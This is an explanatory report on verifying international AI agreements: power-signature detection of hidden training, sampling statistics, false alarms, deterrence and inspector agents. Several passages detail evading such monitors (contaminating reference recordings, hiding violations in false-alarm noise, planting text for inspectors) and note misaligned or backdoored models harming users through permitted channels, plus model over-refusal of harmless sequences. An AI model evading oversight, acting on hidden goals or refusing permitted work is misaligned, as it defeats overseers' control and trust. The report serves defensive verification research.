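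### Recognising the declared work by its current

The pattern of a chip's current over time may reveal more than the total energy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Without needing examples of forbidden work, software learned what the current looked like when the chip was reading prompts, writing answers or idle, and flagged anything else.

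Kimpson then hid training in five ways, such as alternating it with declared inference or running both at once. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Earlier classifiers, which learned from labelled examples of training, were less reliable. Kimpson reports that two of them identified the type of work correctly 97% and 98% of the time, but their detection rates fell as low as 48% and 43% against an evasion method that was not among those examples. Kimpson's experiment did not include that method or hidden inference with an unapproved model, which might look much more like the declared work than training does.

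The method also depends on a reference recording that includes every permitted type of work and nothing else. If the recording leaves out a permitted type, the software raises constant alarms and the verifier notices. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software learns to accept training. When training made up 7% of the data the software learned from, it missed every window of a similar training run and raised no extra alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later run known training on the chip to check that the software still flags it. They would also have to record over several days, because software that learned from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of ordinary answer-writing on other days.

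The experiment used one chip and a model with only 168 million weights. With one probe per chip and the same false-alarm rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. To reduce these, the verifier would have to combine the signals from many chips or accept much slower detection. Kimpson did not test one probe on several chips.

### How much hidden work would matter

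How much hidden work matters depends on the size of its result as well as the amount of computing it uses. A secretly trained model is useful outside only if the operator can send out its weights. Sending them takes days at 40 million bits per second, but would take millions of years through faked breakdowns alone. Secret training would therefore have little immediate value if exact replay works and the pods are physically isolated.

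Short results are much harder to contain. A 3,000-character page of text is 24,000 bits. At 40 million bits per second, it could leave in less than a millisecond, and even an operator using only faked breakdowns could send it out in about three weeks. A page might be enough to describe a flaw in a rival's software or a better way to train models. Cankaya and colleagues regard large hidden computations with tiny outputs as the main remaining risk. For such work, the verifier has to limit the computing as well as the output.

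States would therefore need to set one limit for unexplained output and another for unexplained computing. Cankaya and colleagues leave open which hidden tasks would be dangerous at very low output rates, so states do not yet have a good basis for choosing either limit. The measurements also come from small tests. The figure of 0.1 bits per token is for ordinary prompts and a model with 30 billion weights, and an operator might find prompts that give it more choices.

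It is also unclear how well the checks would work together. If power measurement and current signatures each missed one hidden job in ten, together they would miss one in a hundred only if their failures were independent. Their failures are probably correlated, because both checks depend on the current the chip draws, and a job designed to resemble declared work could fool both. A realistic test would have a skilled team try to hide useful work in a pod while all the checks were running.

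## How many checks are enough, and what follows when one fails?

A verifier can replay only a tiny fraction of the computation a large fleet of chips performs. Whether that is enough depends on how much cheating the verifier needs to rule out and how the two states react when a check fails.

### The sampling formula

Suppose a share p of an operator's requests break the rules. If the verifier picks one request at random, the chance that it is innocent is 1 − p. If the verifier picks n requests independently, the chance that they are all innocent is (1 − p)^n, so

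chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The formula does not include the size of the fleet. Size matters only when the verifier checks a noticeable share of all requests, because each compliant request it rules out slightly raises the share of violations among the rest. With 300 checks and violations in 1% of requests, the chance of detection is 95.3% if the fleet handles 10,000 requests and 95.1% if it handles billions.

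The verifier can also ask how large the violating share could be if every check has passed. By convention, the answer is the share that would give a clean sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Cankaya gives these values:

| Checks | 95% ceiling after a clean sample | Chance of detecting a 1% share | Chance of detecting a 0.1% share |
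|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | almost 100% | 99.995% |

The 95% means that if the violating share had been above the ceiling, the audit would have found a violation at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the share is below the ceiling, which also depends on how suspicious the verifier was before the audit.

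### A fleet of 200,000 chips

Cankaya applies the formula to a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. Each check is a zero-knowledge proof, produced at the speed of the 2024 system zkLLM. With 100 chips, or 0.05% of the fleet, the operator could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to check one request in 1.6 million. If every proof passed, the verifier could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

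But 0.028% of 17 billion is about 4.8 million requests. An operator that broke the rules 4.8 million times in a day would still have a 5% chance of passing the audit.

An operator that committed about 4.8 million violations every day would have only a 0.25% chance of passing two days in a row. Over a year, the verifier would make almost 4 million checks. If they were all clean, the ceiling would still be about 4.8 million violations, but for the whole year, or about 13,000 a day. In general, if every check is clean, checking one request in k leaves room for about 3 × k violations, however long the period.

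Sampling therefore works well against cheating that takes a great many requests, such as serving an unapproved model to the public, but much less well against rare violations. If a weapons team sent 1,000 forbidden requests a day, the verifier would have a 0.06% chance of catching one on any given day and about a 21% chance over a year. If the team needed only one answer, the chance of catching that request would be one in 1.6 million.

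Cankaya concludes that verification becomes statistically useful with "hundreds to thousands of checks per audit window". That is enough for a rule about what most of a fleet does, but not nearly enough for one that a single request can break. To rule out more than 1,000 violations in a day from that day's evidence, the verifier would need to check about 51 million requests, or 0.3% of the total. If a replay took as much computing as the original work, each of the three clusters in the auditing environment would need about 600 chips. An operator with 200,000 chips could spare them, but the environment would be much harder to guard than the three server racks Cankaya has in mind, and it would open 51 million private conversations a day.

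Cankaya points out that checking single forward passes instead of whole answers would take less computation per check, so the verifier could make more checks. The saving is limited because an auditor who wants to replay the 400th pass must first process all the text before it.

### When the formula holds

The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict or influence the choice of sample, so the verifier should choose only after receiving the hashes. One commenter on LessWrong, where Cankaya also posted the working paper, worried that the operator would have too much control over how its work maps to hashes. If the verifier picked entries from the manifest, for example, the operator could put a million violations in one entry and give each innocent answer its own entry. Picking equal-sized stretches of traffic would prevent this.

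Sampling also depends on complete records, so it cannot detect hidden sites, which Cankaya and colleagues leave outside their design. Even at a monitored site, an operator might drop some hashes before they reached the verifier. Cankaya suggests that the taps could sign a running summary of all the hashes so far, so that a missing one would leave a visible gap.

Finally, the formula assumes that each check detects any violation it examines. If a check detects only a share s of violations, the ceiling rises from 3/n to 3/(n × s). Software that detected one violation in ten would raise the ceiling in Cankaya's example to 0.28%, or 48 million requests a day. Exact replay should detect almost every substituted model, but software that classifies the purpose of a conversation will miss more violations.

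The verifier could estimate s by planting known violations and counting how many the checks find. The planted violations have to be as well hidden as real ones. In Kimpson's power-cable experiment, when a little training contaminated the reference recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed all the training in one run that shared the chip with declared work. A test using only ordinary training would not have revealed this failure.

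### What a mismatch can mean

Cankaya writes that a failed check "does not come with a label". The cause could be cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or screening software that misjudged an unusual case.

Exact replay leaves fewer possible explanations for a mismatch. Cankaya argues that an operator that has recorded the conditions of a run can no longer blame rounding. But the record may contain an honest mistake, such as the wrong software version. Investigators could test for this by repeating the replay with other settings until one reproduced the original result to the last bit.

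Investigators could use the size of the discrepancy to decide where to start. In Cankaya's experiments, changing the number format had the largest effect, followed by the attention software and then the type of chip. Batch size had one of the smallest effects. The effects of separate causes were roughly additive, so investigators could correct one error at a time and see whether the discrepancy shrank.

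Finding the true settings does not show whether a mismatch was deliberate. If the record lists four requests in a batch and the replay matches only with five, the operator's software may have miscounted, or the operator may have hidden a request. A random bit flip in the original run is even harder to diagnose, because no choice of settings will reproduce it. The best clue may be whether the problem recurs. Random faults should be scattered across all kinds of work, while an operator that benefits from cheating will usually want to cheat again.

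### Why false alarms matter

When violations are rare, even a very low error rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the verifier in Cankaya's example makes 4 million checks a year, one check in 100,000 fails for innocent reasons, and one request in a million breaks the rules. The verifier would see about 40 false alarms a year and four real ones, so a state that treated every alarm as a violation would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

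If the states get used to dismissing alarms, cheating becomes less risky. If a 10% chance of detection would deter a state when every detection led to punishment, a 50% chance would be needed when only one detection in five did.

Overreacting to a failed check is also dangerous. Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly if the verifier treats every technical fault as deliberate, and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a coalition that votes on whether to retaliate. It treats each voting rule as a classifier with its own true and false positive rates. Requiring more votes would make wrongful retaliation less likely but also let more real attackers go unpunished.

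Game theorists have studied this problem in arms control. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces inspection games back to early work by Dresher and Kuhn on arms-reduction treaties, and describes later versions that include both false alarms and missed violations. In the typical solution, the inspector inspects only some of the time and the other party cheats some of the time. If the other party never cheated, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, and the other party would then gain by cheating. A treaty that fixed the number of automated checks in advance would remove the inspector's incentive to skip them.

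### The critics' case

Two commenters on LessWrong thought false alarms undermined Cankaya's whole deterrence argument. One expected the AI programs that screen for banned uses to raise so many false alarms that a cheating operator could persuade the verifier to ignore them. The commenter implied that a fixed limit on computing or a list of approved models would not have this weakness.

The other commenter argued that catching a cheater once is enough only if an alarm really means cheating. An operator could cheat without avoiding the random samples, by keeping its violations within the normal range of errors while the verifier learned from false alarms to dismiss anomalies. The commenter also did not accept that this was a political question Cankaya could set aside, because the detector's error rate limits what any investigation can establish. The commenter could not think of anything that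 someone could build to solve the problem.

The objection is strong for a single alarm but weaker for the yearly total. If the verifier knows that honest work causes about 40 alarms a year, it can expect an honest operator's count to usually fall between about 27 and 53. An operator could hide perhaps a dozen extra alarms in that range, which at Cankaya's sampling rate corresponds to about 52,000 violating requests a day. With one false alarm per 1,000 checks, it could hide about 540,000 a day. False alarms therefore let an operator hide more violations, but only a limited number, and that number grows more slowly than the false-alarm rate.

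This defence depends on the verifier knowing the honest error rate. An operator could inflate that rate by causing extra faults during the trial period, and new software or new customers could change it later. Even a clear excess of alarms would show only that something was wrong, not which alarms were real.

### How much detection deters a state

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out the deterrence condition for two powers that agree to pause frontier AI. In the main example, a state gets a payoff of 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 if the other state discovers the advance in time and restarts its own development. These numbers are illustrative. If d is the chance of timely discovery, cheating does not pay when

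3.2 × (1 − d) + 1.0 × d ≤ 2.5,

which gives d ≥ 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

A detection chance of 32% can therefore be enough to deter a rational state, but a state that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of success. A verifier that also wants protection against miscalculation needs far more monitoring. In Gan's model, the chance of discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce against a cheater. Over 12 months, an average of one finding every 31 months is enough to deter. Reducing the cheater's chance of success to 5% would require an average of one finding every four months.

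The window also shrinks during a pause, because both states keep adding chips and a secret project can catch up faster. In Gan's example, it shrinks from 12 months to 5.7 months after two years, so deterrence then takes about twice as much monitoring. Cankaya's system lets the verifier examine old records years later, but discovering a violation after the window has closed does little to deter cheating. Cankaya acknowledges in a footnote that consequences for cheating have to come in time.

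Gan's condition covers truthful findings, but false findings could end the agreement even if both states complied. If false ones occurred once a year on average and each led a state to restart development, a three-year pause would have about a 5% chance of lasting to the end.

### Agreeing on an investigation in advance

Cankaya proposes testing the system before it goes into use, finding the typical causes of false alarms, and agreeing on stages of disclosure and investigation that end by attributing a failure to error or malice. The 3/n rule applies here too, so showing that fewer than one honest check in a million fails would take about 3 million honest checks without a failure. Kimpson's monitor raised no false alarms in 28 minutes of declared answer-writing, but a test that short could not rule out a rate as high as about six an hour.

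Cankaya asks readers what nuclear, chemical and biological verification could teach about these stages. Using parts of the existing design, the states might agree on this sequence:

1. The clusters repeat the replay on different chips. If it now passes, the fault was in the auditing equipment.
2. The operator may correct its record by a deadline. An exact match with the corrected settings would settle the technical question, but the parties would log the correction, since many similar corrections would be suspicious.
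3. The verifier draws extra random checks from the same pod and period. With 3,000 more, it would have a 95% chance of finding another violation if 0.1% of that work was false.
4. If the problem remains unexplained, the clusters release the hashes of the disputed data and a few agreed facts, such as the declared model, and inspectors examine the pod.

Each stage reveals more about the operator, so a verifier might provoke failures to learn secrets. The agreed limit on faults in the verifier's own equipment would help prevent this. The stages also might not establish intent, although Cankaya hopes they will. The states could make intent matter less by attaching modest consequences to unexplained failures themselves. For example, an operator that had more than an agreed number of unexplained failures might have to shut down a pod until inspectors had checked it.

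In nuclear safeguards, what the International Atomic Energy Agency calls an anomaly leads to an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. Kimpson compares an alarm from the power monitor to such an anomaly. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declared work. The comparison suits the monitor because it can detect undeclared work but can't identify what the work was. It even flagged a training run that discarded every change to the model.

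Technical papers tend to cover how to check compliance and leave the rest of an agreement to diplomats. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, divides an AI agreement into its rules, the institutions that resolve disputes and punish violations, and the mechanisms that check compliance, and covers only the mechanisms. But the three are hard to design separately, because the error rate of the checks determines how many disputes the institutions will have to handle.

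### A cheater that may not fear being caught

Cankaya considers governments and companies as adversaries. Another LessWrong commenter asked about a case in which the operator complies but the AI model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could do harm through permitted channels, for example by inserting a flaw into a customer's software. Its answers would pass a replay, as would those of a model with a backdoor.

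The commenter also argued that deterrence might fail, because it works only on an adversary that cares what happens after it is caught. An adversary that does not care loses nothing by being caught. In the deterrence condition, the chance of detection multiplied by that loss is therefore zero, however many checks the verifier makes, and any gain makes cheating worthwhile. Some misaligned models might still be deterrable if they had long-term goals that retraining or withdrawal would frustrate, but a verifier could not count on this without knowing the model's goals.

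Against a model that can't be deterred, a check is useful only if it catches the harmful act early enough to limit the damage. Sampling one request in 1.6 million would almost never catch a single act, and a check months later might come too late. But the operator here has strong reason to help. It already holds the plaintext, so it could screen every answer before release, rather than a random sample afterwards, without showing anything to a rival. Preventing the harm would then depend on the operator's own safeguards, and Cankaya's records could help investigators trace what the model had done.

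## Why is it hard to keep approved models from prohibited uses?

Suppose a government office asks a model on the approved list to write 300 short comments about a planned port, each in the voice of a different local resident. The replay reproduces every token, and the manifest correctly describes the work as answers to prompts. The computation is the same whether the office uses the comments as sample data to test a public consultation website, which is legitimate, or posts them from 300 fake accounts, which is a covert influence campaign that Cankaya's sample rules forbid.

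For this reason, Cankaya considers the prohibited use of an approved model the hardest violation to detect. Some earlier work does not address the problem. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report covers three goals: tracking chips, checking that known chips are not doing large-scale training, and certifying tests of models. A verifier could achieve all three without judging anyone's purpose. Cankaya and colleagues, who designed the Secure Gateway Device, also do not address whether declared work complies with the rules.

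### Would such a system catch everything else?

Cankaya further claims that a system able to detect prohibited uses could also detect unapproved models and covert training. This claim depends on replay, because the system has to account for an answer by replaying it before an auditor can judge what the answer was for. An unapproved model would fail at the replay step.

The claim would fail without replay. A whistleblower could expose the port campaign without knowing which model wrote the comments, and a program that scanned outgoing text might recognise the campaign, but neither would reveal the use of an unapproved model.

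Replay can catch unapproved models whose answers cross the tap, provided the verifier samples enough of those answers. It is less effective against covert training, which may leave no outgoing traffic to replay. Detecting covert training requires separate checks on the chips' time, power and memory, and judging the purpose of conversations does not help with those checks. Screening for prohibited uses is therefore an addition to the other checks, and states that could not agree on it could leave it out without weakening the rest.

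### Why a complete record may not reveal the purpose

The same request can serve a lawful or a prohibited purpose. A bank's security team and a criminal might both ask a model to find the weak points in a login program. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's work on detecting cyber misuse, notes that harmful prompts closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming requests, which are even more common. An auditor with a perfect copy of the conversation would still need to know whether the person asking had permission to test the program.

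That information is often not in the record. The tap's hashes can prove that 300 comments left the pod, but not who posted them or where. The manifest might name the customer as a market research firm, but the operator writes the manifest and, in the worst case, controls the firm.

An AI agent leaves more evidence than a chatbot because it also searches the web, runs programs and sends messages. But the software that runs the agent usually also writes the log of these actions. *Hearsay* (2026) points out that no second party confirms such logs, and tests a remedy in which a separate program keeps its own record. In one set of runs, this method exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. A network tap similarly protects messages that cross it, because the operator can't change them after committing to them. But the tap can't show what the recipient did with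 a message.

A user may also spread harmful work over many innocent-looking requests. Instead of asking for 300 comments at once, the office could ask which local issues people in the port town care about, then request a short paragraph about fishing, then a translation. If the project took 20 requests and the verifier sampled one request in 1.6 million, as in Cankaya's example fleet, the chance of drawing any of them would be about one in 80,000. The chance of drawing at least two, which an auditor would need to connect them, would be about one in 13 billion.

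The verifier could instead pick customer accounts at random and read a whole week of requests from each. This would reveal patterns that don't show in single requests, but it would intrude much more on those customers. An operator that ran the accounts itself could also split a prohibited project among 20 of them.

### Military exemptions and disputed definitions

A navy might use an approved model to schedule repairs and to look for flaws in a rival's communications software. It would be reluctant to let the rival's computers read either conversation with the model, even in a guarded room, so states may insist on exempting military systems. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive domains such as weapons.

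An exemption could hide any prohibited use. If 5% of the fleet in Cankaya's example were exempt, those 10,000 chips could answer about 850 million requests a day without screening. A narrower exemption would cover only content screening. The clusters in the auditing environment would still replay military requests and confirm that the model was on the list, but would not check what the answers were for. This would not satisfy a navy that refused to open its records at all.

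Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement might restrict specialised military models through their data, for example by limiting training on weapons data. Auditors could check compliance with such a rule without judging each request. But Baker and colleagues warn that narrow military applications may often need only small-scale AI, which most of the methods they study would not detect.

The states also have to agree on what they are banning. One state might define a covert influence campaign as any political message whose author conceals a government's involvement. The other might exempt public health messages or posts aimed at its own citizens. If a government office secretly paid bloggers to recommend a vaccine, the same records would show a violation under the first definition but not the second.

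A rule based on visible features would be easier to apply. For example, it could bar a customer from generating more than 50 political comments a day in the voices of different people. Auditors could count those fairly reliably, but an operator could stay at 49 or use more accounts, and a novelist or a polling firm might exceed the limit innocently. Baker and colleagues make the general point that even if a verifier can prove compliance with a technical rule, someone still has to show that the rule achieves the policy's aim.

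### Inspector agents

Cankaya suggests that inspector agents do the screening. These are AI systems that read the opened records inside the auditing environment. Each agent compares a record with the agreed rules and returns a verdict from a short, fixed list. Older moderation software that looks for keywords or simple patterns would often miss a record's meaning, especially if the operator was trying to fool it.

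Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a protocol of this kind for checking private files:

1. The files' owner hashes every file and commits to the list of hashes. The owner also limits the number of questions, for example to 40.
2. The verifier's AI agent breaks a broad question into simple ones that an auditor can answer with true or false.
3. An AI auditor in a trusted execution environment (TEE) searches the files and answers each question with true, false, unsure or error. A filter blocks any other reply.
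4. The owner and the auditor both sign a running hash of everything the auditor has read. The auditor's reasoning goes into an encrypted report that only the owner can open.

A choice among four answers can carry at most two bits, so 40 such questions can reveal at most 80 bits. Rowstron considers this too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key. But seven sessions of 40 true-or-false questions would be enough to extract the whole key, so the parties would have to limit the number of sessions as well as questions. Between rival states, even 80 bits would far exceed the leakage that Cankaya considers safe. The auditing environment would have to use fixed questions agreed in advance and combine the verdicts on many records before releasing anything.

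Rowstron tested the protocol on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The prototype only imitated a TEE and sent the auditor's requests to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the experiment tested the agents' judgement but not the hardware. Two of the five questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the results. When the verifier's agent received a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system correctly answered no to both questions for all 21 sets of code. In a separate test on the project's own code, the system found that the program lacked a limit on questions that a draft of the paper had described.

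The other three questions were more subjective, such as whether an average programmer would call the code production quality. They concerned only the code, so the wrong paper should not have affected the answers, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. (Rowstron reports under 20%, apparently counting all five questions.) The changed answers seemed to be the borderline ones. Deciding whether a set of comments amounts to an influence campaign is closer to these subjective questions than to checking code against a paper, so a treaty inspector might be similarly inconsistent.

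Inspection would probably be fast enough. A full audit of one codebase took 20 to 85 minutes, but most simple questions took less than a minute. At one minute per record, eight inspectors working in parallel could check 11,000 records a day.

Cankaya cites two other systems as precedents. One is an inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's model Claude, which returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals behind its decision. In their demonstration, the inspector used measurements of power, chip utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature to distinguish training from inference and to estimate a model's size. It did not read any conversations, so the demonstration did not test whether an agent can judge what a model is being used for.

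The other precedent, Anthropic's Clio, analyses how customers use Claude and shows the company's staff only high-level summaries. According to Cankaya, Clio catches coordinated misuse, which makes it relevant to harmful work spread over many requests. Anthropic chose not to penalise customers automatically based on Clio's findings. Unlike a treaty inspector, Clio is run by the operator itself to catch misuse by customers, so the operator has no reason to deceive it.

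### When the inspector is unsure or refuses

Allowing an inspector to answer "unsure" avoids forced guesses, but the states then have to decide how to count those answers, and their choice can greatly change the measured results. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a detector of manipulated text that could return an undecided result. Under one way of counting undecided results, the detector caught 94.77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 11.70% of harmless text. Under another, the figures for the same run were 0.80% and 1.51%.

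A model acting as inspector may also refuse to examine dangerous material. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged none of the toxins. A refusal is some evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that the model examined the sequence and recognised the hazard. If the treaty's definition of prohibited use were vague, the choice of inspector would in effect determine what the rule meant.

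Inspection is also difficult because the three clusters in the auditing environment must reach identical verdicts before anything can leave the room. If each state supplied a different inspector, the clusters would constantly disagree about borderline conversations. If all three clusters ran the same inspector with exactly reproducible arithmetic, they would agree, but a conversation that fooled one would fool all three. As a possible compromise, every cluster could run all the inspectors and take a majority vote. The clusters would then compare only the results of their votes, which should match.

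### What misuse classifiers can already do

AI companies already screen conversations for misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe, a small classifier that uses little compute, checks all traffic by reading the activations the model has already computed. It passes anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier, which evaluates each answer together with the question.

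In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it without finding a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. An earlier two-stage version without probes had also withstood the official testers, but experts outside that programme found such methods with substantial effort and automated tools.

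These are encouraging results for a narrow category of harm. Detecting fraud or covert influence will probably be harder, because those tasks use ordinary language and knowledge. A treaty inspector would also face a stronger opponent. Anthropic's testers attacked the system by sending it queries, whereas a state would have to study the inspector's program before allowing it into the auditing environment, so it could practise against an exact copy for months.

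One advantage of probes in an auditing environment is that a replay regenerates the model's activations anyway. But *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that its probes apply one fixed policy to one model, and leaves open whether they would work on other deployed systems. A verifier might therefore need a new probe for every approved model and every change to the list of prohibited uses. The probes also learned from labels assigned by another AI model, so they could repeat its mistakes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that Google's probes did not work reliably on long texts when they were trained on short ones.

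The operator could also try to manipulate an inspector by planting text in the records it reads. Rowstron accepts that the auditor can't avoid reading such text and relies on the signed record to preserve the evidence. The owner commits to the files before the audit, so it can't adapt the text during the audit or remove it afterwards. The same would be true of traffic the operator had already committed to under a treaty. But preserved evidence deters manipulation only if another check is likely to find it.

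Software that looks for planted instructions could provide that check, but it often raises false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the "clean twins" of manipulated conversations and 98% of harmless look-alikes. Training on better-matched examples cut these rates to 17% and 11%, while the probes still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. With the new probes set to flag only 5% of clean twins, the share of attacks they caught varied from model to model. These results suggest that a detector that scores well on ordinary data may have learned the wrong distinction, and that states should test inspectors on pairs of lawful and prohibited conversations that are as similar as possible.

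### One prohibited request in a million

Cankaya's example fleet answers about 17 billion requests a day, of which the verifier samples 11,000. If one request in a million is prohibited, there are 17,000 violations a day. The chance that a day's sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^11,000 ≈ 1.1%.

With 330,000 samples over 30 days, the chance rises to about 28%. Even a perfect inspector could not do better, because it can only check the records it receives.

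If the inspector wrongly flags one lawful request in 1,000, it will raise about 11 false alarms a day, or 330 in 30 days. Over those 30 days, the sample will contain a third of a real violation on average, so there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the proportion of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged, the ratio would still be about 500 to one.

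A second inspector could re-examine the alarms. If it cleared 99% of the false ones and confirmed every real one, the verifier would be left with about three false alarms a month and one real alarm every three months. It might do much worse, because conversations that confuse one AI system may well confuse another. When a replay doesn't match the original result, investigators can look for the settings that reproduce it, but no calculation can settle whether somebody planned to post 300 comments under false names.

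Counting alarms over a long period would not reveal violations at this level either. The 17,000 daily violations would add about four alarms a year to the roughly 4,000 that lawful requests caused, far less than the random variation in that total. But if one request in 1,000 were prohibited, as in a campaign that generated 17 million messages a day, the sample would contain about 11 violations a day. The number of alarms would roughly double, and the verifier would notice within days.

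### Re-examining old records

Cankaya's design lets the verifier run new software on old records, so better inspectors could re-examine earlier samples. This may be the best defence against an operator that has practised evading the current software.

The sample size limits this benefit. Suppose the first inspector recognises a tenth of violations and a later one recognises nine tenths. Having the later inspector check the same 330,000 records would raise the chance of finding a violation from about 3% to 26%. Even a perfect inspector would have only a 28% chance with those records. To reach 95%, it would need about 3 million records, which would take nine months to sample at the same rate.

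Cankaya asks whether progress in AI will help inspectors as much as it helps the systems they monitor. If newer models also help operators disguise their work, inspectors will have an advantage mainly with records from before those models existed. Definitions may also change, so the agreement should require auditors to judge each record by the rules in force when the operator committed to it.

### Screening all traffic inside the facility

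If one request in a million is prohibited, the obvious remedy is to screen every request, which would take relatively little computing. The previous version of Anthropic's screening system added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. Cunningham and colleagues first developed a more accurate version that used about 50% more computing than the previous one, then cut that amount by a factor of more than 40. Together, these figures imply an overhead of roughly 1%, or 2,000 chips in a fleet of 200,000.

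But a flag rate of 0.05% would mean 8.5 million flagged requests a day. Even if the screening caught all 17,000 violations, only one in 500 flagged requests would be a violation. The facility would need several more stages of automated review before a human looked at any of them.

The reliability of screening also depends on who runs it. An operator that wants to stop its customers from committing fraud can run the screening alone, but one that is itself breaking the rules could falsify the results for its own prohibited requests. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes AI review of code and experiment logs at high-risk organisations, and raises the similar concern that outside inspectors would have to confirm that the right review took place every time.

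The verifier could treat the screening as declared work and replay a random sample of it. This would expose an operator that skipped a large share of the reviews. But if the operator falsified only the 17,000 results that mattered, the verifier would again have a 1.1% chance each day of picking one of them. Screening everything would help against a dishonest operator only if the verifier did the work on its own computers. Those computers would need about 2,000 chips instead of a few server racks, and would read every conversation in the data centre. The operator would have to guard far more equipment against leaks, so rival states would probably reject this arrangement.

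### Asking people

People may know a project's purpose even when the records do not show it. An influence campaign, for example, needs somebody to choose its targets, run the accounts and pay the bills. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their layers of verification, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes stationing full-time human auditors inside some high-risk organisations.

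Information from people could also make the technical system more useful. If a whistleblower named a pod and a week, the verifier could challenge that pod's traffic instead of sampling the whole fleet, and the existing commitments would prevent the operator from changing its records in response. But a small operation may involve only a few loyal people, which is why Baker and colleagues doubt that these methods would be robust against small-scale use of AI.

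### Restricting who may use a model

An agreement could avoid some questions about users' purposes by restricting access. Cankaya's sample list already does this for weapons-related work, since it forbids helping unapproved users with high-risk tasks. Suppose the states license 200 laboratories to use a model for advanced virology. Each laboratory signs its requests with a secret key, and the auditing environment checks the signatures. If the model gives detailed help with advanced virology in response to a request without a valid signature, the operator has broken the rule, whatever the user intended.

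Restricting access also makes sampling more effective if the dangerous abilities exist only in models that run on separate pods. Suppose these pods answer 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them are prohibited. A daily sample of 11,000 requests from those pods would have about a 67% chance of including at least one violation. If the same 1,000 requests were scattered among 17 billion, the chance would be about 0.06%.

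This would work well against outsiders, but less well against a state that misused its own licensed laboratory or lent the laboratory's key to someone else. Inspectors could still visit 200 laboratories and compare their requests with the research under way there, which they could not do for every customer of a general chatbot.

### Approving models for narrow uses only

The states could also list permitted uses instead of prohibited ones. The approved-model list might allow a model only to summarise hospital letters, with a fixed system prompt and no web access. An inspector would then have to decide whether an answer was a summary of a hospital letter, which is much easier than deciding whether it could contribute to any of a dozen kinds of harm. The auditing environment could check the system prompt by comparing hashes, which requires no judgement.

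For some tasks, the software could limit which answers the model can return. A model that sorts letters into ten categories needs to return only a single digit. If the software allowed nothing else, an answer could not contain a paragraph of propaganda, and the verifier would not need an inspector agent to check for it.

Even a narrow approval leaves room for misuse. A translation service can translate an influence campaign, and a programming assistant can help write software for fraud. Narrow approval also suits specialised services much better than general chatbots and coding agents, which are commercially valuable because users can ask them for almost anything. States could require narrow approval for a few models with unusually dangerous abilities and rely on sampling to detect mass misuse of the rest, but this system would probably miss rare prohibited uses of general models.

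## How close is such a system to use, and would rival states accept it?

No data centre yet runs the system Cankaya proposes. Some of its parts are commercial products, some have worked in a laboratory, and others exist only on paper. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of the design, reports Cankaya's request to emphasise that it is a proposal and that many of its pieces still need extensive work.

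| Component | Stage in late 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters | Commercial product | Tests on the fastest internal links |
| Taps that copy traffic | Commercial product | A version built for two owners who distrust each other |
| Hashing of copied traffic | Laboratory demonstration | A small device with fixed circuits |
| Secure Gateway Device | Design and software simulation | Hardware |
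| Memory wiping | Laboratory demonstration on small machines | A test on a full AI server with its disks |
| Memory challenges between servers | Design on paper | A first timing experiment |
| Exact replay of inference | Laboratory demonstration | Frontier models and a faster emulator |
| Auditing environment | Design on paper | A prototype of the whole room |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Working prototypes | Long texts and hidden prompts |
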